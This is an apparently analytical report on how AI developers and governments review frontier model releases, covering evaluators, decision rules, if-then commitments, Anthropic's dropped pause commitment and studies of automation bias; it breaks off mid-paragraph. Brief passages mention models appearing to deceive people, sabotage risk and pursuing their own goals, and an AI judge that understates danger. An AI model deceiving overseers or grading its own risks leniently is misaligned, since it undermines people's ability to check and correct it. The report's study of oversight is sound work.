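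In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI did get to test Astra, so the policy doesn't always prevent it from testing new models.

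Reviewing one after the other takes longer than reviewing at the same time. If the Americans used the full 30 days and the British then took 10, the reviews would take 40 days instead of 30. A company that wouldn't wait that long could skip the second review or hold it after release. The models that prompted the September report, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. By then UK AISI could use them like any other customer, but its findings could no longer affect the launch.

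One reason to have governments review a model in sequence, starting with the United States, is that American security agencies may want to know whether it can break into their own systems before a foreign government, even an ally, gets a version without safeguards. But this approach gives up a second opinion, and it puts CAISI, which has stopped publishing its results, ahead of UK AISI, which publishes some of its own.

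### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator would follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before launch.

Embedding an outside evaluator during training could keep its review from delaying the release. Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical release needs 10 days to learn how the company's tests work and study the earlier results, then 4 days with the final version. If it starts when the Capabilities Report is ready on day 24, it finishes on day 38. With safeguards carried over, the company could otherwise release on day 31, so waiting for the evaluator would delay the release by a week. An embedded evaluator would have done the first 10 days' work during training, so it would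 finish on day 28, and the company's panel could read its opinion before deciding.

The last four days of work can't move earlier, because the final version doesn't exist yet. They could also stretch if late training changes the model's behaviour, since much of what the evaluator has learned may no longer apply. But an evaluator who has followed the earlier versions is more likely to notice the change than one who sees only the last.

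Embedding evaluators in a company may weaken their independence. An evaluator who spends months with the company's staff will get to like some of them, and will probably adopt some of their assumptions about which tests matter. If she helps design a test, she will be judging her own work when she reviews the results. She will also learn far more about the company than a visiting evaluator would, so the company will want a say in what she publishes.

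Outside evaluators also depend on the company they evaluate. The Associated Press noted that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who expects to be dropped after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, as does a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who hopes to be reappointed. A fixed term, funding from outside the company and a right to publish would all help.

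Faster review gives outside evaluators less leverage. When a release has to wait for a visiting evaluator, the company must address the evaluator's doubts or openly release the model without doing so. If the review never delays anything, the company can file the report and release on schedule. Embedded evaluators would therefore need another source of leverage, such as a promise that the company will not release a model until it has answered their objections in writing.

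The companies have also agreed to hire auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards are agreed. An independent committee of each company's board should also aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance. The auditor can check that a company followed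 its procedure, including whether the right people read the right report before signing. It is harder to check whether they understood the model, and the accord leaves that to the company.

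## Decision rules fixed in advance: theory and use

Before testing a model, a company can fix a decision rule by writing down what will follow from each result. For instance, a model that scores below 40% on a laboratory test could be released with its existing safeguards, and one that scores above 60% would need High safeguards. The panel would meet only to judge scores in between, which are called the rule's grey zone.

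A decision rule fixed in advance lets a company do much of its thinking before a release is pending, but it also requires the company to decide before it has the best evidence. Economists and lawyers debated this trade-off long before AI models needed approval.

### Rules against case-by-case judgment

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best available action can end up worse off than one that sticks to a rule, even if it is well informed and means well. This happens because other people act on what they expect the government to do later. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that the problem arises even if every household has the same tastes, so it doesn't depend on a conflict of interest.

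One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there. But once people have built them, its best option is to protect them with dams. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If people had believed that no dams would come, they would have lived somewhere else.

In a version with two periods, the government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, other people choose actions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ is the value of the outcome to society. A government that waits until the second period treats $x_1$ as settled and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

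$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

The best plan made at the start has one more term on the left:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right)$$

This is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. If it is zero, deciding late does no harm.

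Fixing a release rule in advance probably has some value in an AI company. Suppose a product team signs up customers and books a launch event while the safeguards are half built. On the day, going ahead may look like the best choice because cancelling would waste that work. A team that expects this has little reason to build safeguards early, but would start sooner if it believed the company would refuse to release without them. Anthropic has reported an effect of this kind. It said its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard before its models needed it.

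The argument assumes that other people can at least partly predict the decision and that the decision-maker can't easily abandon the rule. Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and suggested making them slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they proposed a two-year delay before new rules took effect. OpenAI would release about 14 main models in that time at its average pace of one every 53 days. A more practical version for an AI company would bar rule changes from applying to any model already in testing.

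Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between them largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a standard because it depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. An indicative threshold of 50% on a particular test is closer to a rule.

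Writing a detailed rule saves time if it covers enough cases. Say staff need 60 days to write the rule and 2 days to apply it to each model, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 7 days to apply. The rule takes 50 more days to write but saves 5 days per model, so it breaks even after ten models. That would take about a year and a half at OpenAI's pace and ten months at Anthropic's. If the tests behind the rule go out of date within a year, only Anthropic would recover the extra writing time.

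A rule could speed up releases even if writing it takes more staff time than it ever saves. Staff can write the rule while the model is still in training, when the work doesn't delay the release, but they can apply a standard only once the results are in.

Kaplow also treated when to decide and how much detail to include as separate questions. A rule written in advance can be complicated, so a company that dislikes crude cut-offs can still decide beforehand. But his comparison assumes that someone could work out the right content ahead of time with enough effort, which may be impossible for a capability that no model has yet shown.

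According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold is specific enough if several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. A company could check this by giving the same Capabilities Report to two groups of reviewers who don't talk to each other.

### If-then commitments and risk thresholds

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

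People can support such a promise even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them next year think the promise will soon bring real protections, while those who expect them in thirty years think it will require little more than some testing. This makes it easier to agree beforehand than after a model has produced a worrying score and its launch is at stake.

Karnofsky's example of a trigger is a model whose advice could give an attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. This is much more exact than "meaningful" help, but testers still can't measure it directly. The closest safe substitute is a laboratory study in which people attempt similar tasks with harmless materials, which is expensive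 and slow. Testers can also have a human expert play the AI model to learn which steps people need most help with, then build quicker tests from the transcripts. In 2024 most evaluations were simpler still, such as biology questions that would be easier for a model than guiding a real attack.

A rule can fix in advance an exact trigger and the protections it requires, but reviewers still have to decide whether a model has met the trigger. To do that, they must judge how well a quiz score reflects the capability they fear.

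If-then commitments also depend on people being able to foresee and prevent the danger, and on somebody enforcing them. Karnofsky thought they were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He also wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that they could include an "escape clause" for when a less careful developer was about to take the lead.

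Companies could instead set a limit on the risk they will accept, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight hours. A threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

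A risk threshold directly addresses harm, which is the actual concern. It also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after seeing the results, that its level of risk is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a fixed limit gives staff a reason to produce estimates just below it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also think a risk threshold should inform a decision rather than settle it, at least until the estimates improve.

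The advice to treat the number as one consideration among several is sensible, but reviewers still have to weigh it against the others, and a company under pressure can give it whatever weight it likes.

### When a panel is worth convening

A simple decision model shows when a review is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Let $H$ be the loss from releasing it without the extra safeguards if it has crossed, $D$ the loss from restricting it if it hasn't, and $R$ the loss from holding a review, including any delay.

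Without a review, releasing has an expected cost of $pH$ and restricting has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. The company should release only if the first is smaller, which means

$$p < \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If a wrong restriction does damage $D = 1$ and a wrong release does damage $H = 99$, the company should restrict a model whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1%. The company should therefore restrict even a model it is 98% sure is harmless.

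A panel that is never wrong prevents both kinds of mistake but adds a loss of $R$ each time it meets. It is worth convening if $R$ is below both $pH$ and $(1-p)D$. This holds for $p$ between about 0.1% and 90% when $R = 0.1$, and between about 0.5% and 50% when $R = 0.5$.

Real panels make mistakes. Suppose the panel misses one true crossing in five but never raises a false alarm. Its expected cost is $R + 0.2pH$. It beats releasing if

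$$p > \frac{R}{0.8H}$$

and beats restricting if

$$p < \frac{D-R}{D+0.2H}$$

With $R = 0.1$, the range shrinks to about 0.13% to 4.3%. Above 4.3%, restricting by default beats deliberating.

If a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, clearance by this panel lowers that chance only to about 2.2%, still above the 1% limit. The company should restrict the model whatever the panel concludes, so it gains nothing from the review. This holds whenever the initial chance is above 4.8%, even if the review is free.

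False alarms matter much less with these numbers. If the panel catches every crossing but wrongly flags one harmless model in five, it is worth convening at any $p$ from about 0.3% to 87.5%.

| Invented panel | Cost of review | Chance of crossing at which it is worth convening |
|---|---|---|
| never wrong | 0.1 | 0.1% to 90% |
| never wrong | 0.5 | 0.5% to 50% |
| misses one crossing in five | 0.1 | 0.13% to 4.3% |
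| flags one harmless model in five | 0.1 | 0.3% to 87.5% |

These losses are all invented, and the percentages depend on them. If a wrong release is only 9 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the panel that misses one crossing in five is worth convening when the probability of a crossing is between about 1.4% and 32%. Whatever the numbers, a review is most valuable when the company is close to undecided between release and restriction, and a more expensive review is worth holding over a narrower range of probabilities. Missed crossings reduce a panel's value much more than false alarms do, as long as a wrong release is much worse than a wrong restriction.

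The loss from holding a review, $R$, depends on the release schedule. It is little more than the reviewers' time if engineers are still building safeguards, but could be many times higher if the review is the last step before launch. So a company might reasonably skip the review for a routine update but hold one for a new kind of model that has the same chance of being dangerous.

The weakest part of the model is $p$, because someone has to estimate it before deciding whether to hold a review. Quick automated tests can give a rough figure. But if one reviewer estimates 3% and another 10%, as in the earlier example, the first should want the panel that misses crossings to meet, and the second should want to restrict at once. A rule that links scores directly to actions can avoid this disagreement, but whoever writes the rule still has to estimate $p$ in advance.

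### Cut-offs, margins and expiring approvals

Most developers have fixed some consequences in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

These companies differ on how exact the triggers should be. xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative test scores. Microsoft chose thresholds described in words because they offered "important flexibility" while people were still learning how to assess these risks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Measurable tiers make it easier for outsiders to catch a company ignoring its own rule, but they also commit the company to tests that may soon be too easy.

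A grey zone is a compromise between the two approaches. British nuclear regulation similarly treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Neither label applies to risks between those limits, which differ by a factor of 100. In an AI company, the grey zone determines how much work the panel has. If three models in ten fall inside it, a panel that used to spend 7 days on every model would spend an average of 2.1 days per model. The saving would disappear if staff set the zone so wide that nearly every frontier model fell inside it.

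Rules can also include a safety margin. Karnofsky described a "buffer" that makes protections compulsory when tests suggest a model is close to a dangerous capability, before it clearly has it. This allows for imperfect tests and for improvements made after testing, but someone must choose its size. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, meant to give warning before further scaling took a model over a threshold. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish that buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so nobody could check the sixfold figure.

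Approvals could also expire. A company might approve a model for six months and then withdraw it unless the panel renewed the approval. The first decision would be easier, because reviewers would be committing to less and could look at real use before renewing. But a panel that is already busy half the time, as in the earlier queue example, would have no spare time if it also did one full renewal for each model. If renewals took 2 days instead of 7, it would be busy about 64% of the time.

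### What happens when time runs out

A time limit needs a default outcome in case the reviewers don't decide in time. If the limit is ten days and the default is to release, a reviewer with doubts has ten days to establish them, and a product team that answers her questions slowly gets its launch. A reviewer who expects the model to be harmless can leave the report unread and still get the result he wanted.

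If the default is to withhold the model, the product team has to hurry, and a reviewer with doubts can keep it from release by delaying. A reviewer who thinks the model is harmless has to show that it is.

| | Default to release | Default to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who must finish in time | reviewers with doubts | people who want the release |
| Who gains from delay | people who want the release | reviewers with doubts |
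| What an unread report leads to | release | no release |

A company can abuse a default to release by getting approval without real review and without anyone having to sign, and a panel can abuse a default to hold by vetoing a release without giving a reason. OpenAI ruled out the second kind of abuse when it denied its Safety Advisory Group the power to "filibuster".

In the decision model, the best default for an unfinished review depends on $p$. When $p$ is 3%, the expected loss is 2.97 for release and 0.97 for a hold. When $p$ is 0.5%, it is 0.495 for release and 0.995 for a hold. A company could therefore default to release for models well below every indicative threshold and to a hold for the others.

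A review that runs late is itself evidence that the model may be dangerous. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of having crossed the threshold. If reviews run late for 40% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a late review raises that chance to about 2%. The company should then hold a model that it would have released without any review. This assumes that reviews run late because the evidence is difficult. Lateness is weaker evidence if reviewers who dislike the model are stalling or the panel is busy with another model.

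If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for urgent monitoring alerts passes without a decision, the default is to hold. The American executive order works more like a default to release, since a company may go ahead after 30 days even if officials have reached no conclusion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a default for sign-off.

### Objections to deciding early

People who write a rule early will miss some evidence. They might choose a biology test that models soon learn to pass without being dangerous, or overlook a new kind of attack. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what someone in 2020 might have listed as grounds for pausing AI development, such as a model appearing to deceive people. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and that companies should pause. It is also possible that a sensible person in 2020 would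 have picked the wrong signs. The post can't settle which is right, because nobody made the commitments at the time, but it shows why an old trigger may fail to persuade anyone when a model meets it.

Karnofsky replies that writing rules doesn't require perfect foresight, because many dangers call for the same protections. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, would help against threats that nobody has thought of yet. A company can also allow exceptions if whoever makes one must explain it in writing before the release. That would preserve much of the benefit Kydland and Prescott wanted from simple rules, since everyone could see the departure. Exceptions would have to be rare, though, or staff would start planning on them.

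Another objection is that scores become targets. Once a score of 60% triggers expensive safeguards, staff have a reason to prefer tests and settings that produce 58%. Even honest staff might stop looking for a better scaffold once the result is convenient. Secret tests, outside testers and a grey zone on both sides of the cut-off all make this harder. Replacing numbers with thresholds written in words doesn't solve the problem, because a company can argue its way around those too.

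A rule can also discourage reviewers from making the finding that triggers it. In the decision model, the company should restrict the model when the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 1%. If the trigger brings a long pause, so that a needless restriction causes a loss of 20 instead of 1, that limit rises to about 17%. If the company also bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong release and the public bears the rest, the limit that suits the company rises to about 67%. A reviewer who knows the consequences of the finding will then face pressure to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even though the evidence is the same.

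Companies can reduce this pressure by making each trigger less disruptive, for example by requiring several small steps instead of one pause. They can also let people who don't bear its consequences make the finding. A "cannot rule out" finding also helps if it requires only safeguards the company already has. Anthropic responded by removing the most burdensome consequence.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

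In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the September 2023 commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main reason was that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk.

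On 10 February, after its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its entry-level researcher threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

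This sequence fits Anthropic's account of how thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements distort findings. It would look much the same if the company had moved the threshold because its models were approaching it. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic no longer promises to write one. But it had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports on future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so some of that work would have continued.

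Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. In the comments on the post's LessWrong version, he added that he had always expected if-then commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation. Political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he hoped. He also thought people should expect a completely new approach to managing risk to change dramatically.

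His earlier writing supports part of this defence. The 2024 article discussed escape clauses and called for regulation. But it also described commitments to delay a model "if needed", and one commenter found it odd to read that as including an unstated exception for when competitors weren't delaying. In a more serious complaint in the same thread, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treated the change as a question of trust.

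The commenter's argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's. A rule changes what people do beforehand only if they believe it will still apply when it becomes inconvenient. By that test, the old commitment seems to have worked for a while, since teams hired staff to meet it and some outsiders relied on it. After February 2026, people have more reason to doubt the next commitment.

Researchers at GovAI at first reacted rather negatively. They thought dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, while a Risk Report that disclosed a high risk and justified the release anyway would attract less attention. But they were less concerned than others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and partly because the escape clause had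 always made the commitment conditional. The first version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended them to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

They saw three options for the company. It could honour the commitment and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option and became more positive overall, although they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added openness.

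Their preference is reasonable if those are the only options, but the two arguments for the change don't support it equally well. The competition argument is about the size of $H$. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar model, Anthropic's release adds only a tenth, and the 1% limit rises to about 9%. That is a valid reason to release more readily, provided the estimate is honest. A company that ignored nine-tenths of the harm because other people would suffer it would get the same 9%, so outsiders need to see the reasoning as well as the result.

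The argument about incentives supports changing who makes the finding, or how much depends on it, more than it supports removing the pause. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have required board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. Board members also have an interest in the company's success, but they are less tied to the launch schedule than the staff who run the tests.

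Anthropic's pause in November, nine months after it dropped the commitment, suggests that a company can stop without a rule that forces it to. But a pause that depends on executives' judgment at the time is hard to plan around. A product team that wants to know in March whether its model will ship in June without finished safeguards has to guess what the executives will think.

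## Experiments on human judgment and fixed rules

A company that relies on its executives' judgment instead of a fixed rule assumes that they will judge at least as well as the rule would. Psychologists have tested this kind of assumption since the 1950s, mostly with doctors, psychologists and other professionals. How far their results apply to panels deciding whether to release an AI model depends on how similar the work is.

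### Formulas and experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from the same facts. An expert can weigh them in their head, or a formula can give each one a fixed weight. Meehl reviewed twenty studies on subjects including academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently did better than the experts, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

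By 1996 there were 136 such comparisons. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half, neither had a clear lead. (Some retellings are harsher on the experts. A passage reproduced by Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts their share at no more than 5%.)

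Later studies found a smaller advantage for formulas over human judgment. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies and found formulas only "somewhat" more accurate than clinicians. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and a machine-learning model 67%, which is not a significant difference. The therapists' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they didn't get noticeably better as they saw more patients.

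Even a tie favours the formula when time is short, because it gives its answer at once.

Formulas do well largely because they are consistent. A person who sees the same file twice may judge it differently the second time, and the difference is pure error. If a reviewer's judgments would have a correlation of $r$ with the truth without this wobble, and their ratings of the same file on two occasions have a correlation of $q$, then the correlation they actually achieve is

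$$r\sqrt{q}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $q = 0.64$, the reviewer achieves only 0.4. A formula that weighed the facts as the reviewer does, but consistently, would achieve 0.5.

Researchers have fitted formulas to experts' past judgments and compared the formulas' accuracy with the experts'. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists a study in which nine physicians estimated the chance of serious heart disease from five facts about each patient. The formulas built from their judgments did slightly better than the physicians. In another study, on guessing IQ scores from inkblot tests, the formulas did worse than the experts.

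Most of the formulas that beat experts were also fitted to many past cases with known outcomes, as *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* explains for medicine. AI developers have no comparable set of past models, some of which led to a catastrophe and some of which did not, so an indicative threshold of 50% on a biology test is an expert opinion written down in advance.

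*Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice* compares two scoring rules with a formula fitted to outcomes. Researchers based the rules on signs that a panel of experts agreed would predict lasting pain. Both rules predicted less well than the formula. The data didn't include exactly the signs the panel had asked for, so the comparison may be unfair to the experts.

Rare outcomes are hard to predict even with good data. Suppose a rule catches 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, about 98% of the rule's flags are false alarms. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that critics of formulas for predicting suicide raise this problem and add that the formulas miss most deaths. But experts aren't a safe alternative, because clinicians predict suicide risk only marginally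 better than chance, according to research cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

The research supports fixed rules for a release panel mainly because they are consistent. A rule would treat a model due to launch on Friday the same as one with no launch date. But if the cut-off were wrong, the panel would make the same mistake about every model, and nobody would discover it without known outcomes to check against.

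Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It is hard to distinguish evidence this decisive from an ordinary doubt about the formula's prediction.

### Overruling a machine, or failing to

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is good reason not to. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced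 readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 84.9%.

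People also make the opposite mistake and trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion, after finding that people who had watched a formula make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), giving physicians access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted its good answers, or asked it poor questions.

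*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges, who have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. The judges could override a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges were acting on relevant facts that the algorithm did not have.

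The researchers could tell the two groups apart because courts learn what released defendants go on to do. A panel that overrules a high test score and releases the model usually gets no such feedback. If nothing terrible happens, the panel may have been right, or the model may be dangerous but not yet have been used to do harm, so the panel's members can't learn from that outcome whether they belong with the 10% or the 90%.

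Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, so the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable without correcting it. He also argued that it lets the agency and the seller blame the overseer when something goes wrong. For AI releases, his argument implies that a sign-off could do harm by reassuring the public about tests the signer couldn't really question.

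People with a machine often do better than people without one, even if they sometimes defer to it wrongly, and the good judges show that oversight can work when the right people do it. Neither fact helps a company that can't tell whether its reviewers are any good. Removing the panel wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide what the scores mean. Green's remedy fits better, since he wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

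A company could test its panel by planting errors, as the medical trials did. It might insert a serious flaw into one of the tests in a Capabilities Report, give the panel the altered report, and reveal the change before anyone signed. That would help to show whether the panel properly checks the reports it approves. The panel might miss the flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted.

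A few successes wouldn't prove much, because a panel that catches only half of planted flaws would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

### Reports that a model helped to write

An AI model's advice may reach a release panel as part of the evidence, as when Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 help analyse its own test results. Reviewers reading a report produced this way don't see a separate recommendation they could ignore.

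Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in medicine in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

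References made the physicians more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if the AI's sources didn't seem to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign whether the sources seemed supportive, so harder questions might explain part of the gap. But a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it matters for safety reports because they contain many references. The physicians had also committed to their own answers first, which evidently didn't protect them enough.

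Models also grade the tests, and they may be too lenient. *FUSE* (2026), which evaluates dangerous capabilities, compared an AI judge with three experts on chemical and biological safety. In tests of how well models' defences held up, the judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts', and it understated the danger most in the cases the experts thought worst. It was better at ranking results than at scoring them. A company could use such a judge to find the more dangerous of two models, but its score of 60 might not mean the same as an expert's.

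Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share the same leniency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four models assess 50 medical answers. The models passed 16 answers that the stricter of two clinicians would have failed when a two-two tie counted as a pass, and about half as many when all four had to agree.

Conference peer review is the largest source of evidence on reviewers who use AI. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Some reviewers had to work without language models. Others could use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The two policies led to nearly the same scores and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%).

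This result is less reassuring because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way it forbade, so the groups' behavior differed less than their instructions did. Neither policy allowed a model to judge the paper, so the trial couldn't measure how an officially provided model verdict affects reviewers. It does suggest that a developer can't keep AI out of its panel's reasoning just by prohibiting it.

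Observational studies have found some leniency in AI-assisted reviewing. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a comparison in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that summaries of reviews that seemed AI-assisted recommended acceptance more often at the same scores. Both findings rest on guesses about who used AI, and hurried reviewers may be more lenient and more likely to use it.

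People may also accept a criticism they can't assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. The same comment appeared for three criticisms: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." A panel of company leaders reading about virology could easily be in the same position.

People may rely on AI less in ordinary work than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied a chatbot that prepared assessments for real consultations. Physicians' notes written with the chatbot were statistically indistinguishable from those written without it. But this comparison could have missed physicians deferring to the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong.

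Some designs reduce overreliance on AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations, half of them with planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on a single full AI answer, but seemed to rely less on the AI when they saw two contrasting answers.

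A developer could easily adopt the second idea by having one model write the case that a threshold has been crossed and another write the case that it hasn't. The benchmark figure is harder to supply, because nobody knows how often AI-written safety reports are wrong. The coloured lights would work only if the other models didn't miss the same problems as the first.

### More time

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on the advice they are given. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. Each time, half of the images had a time limit.

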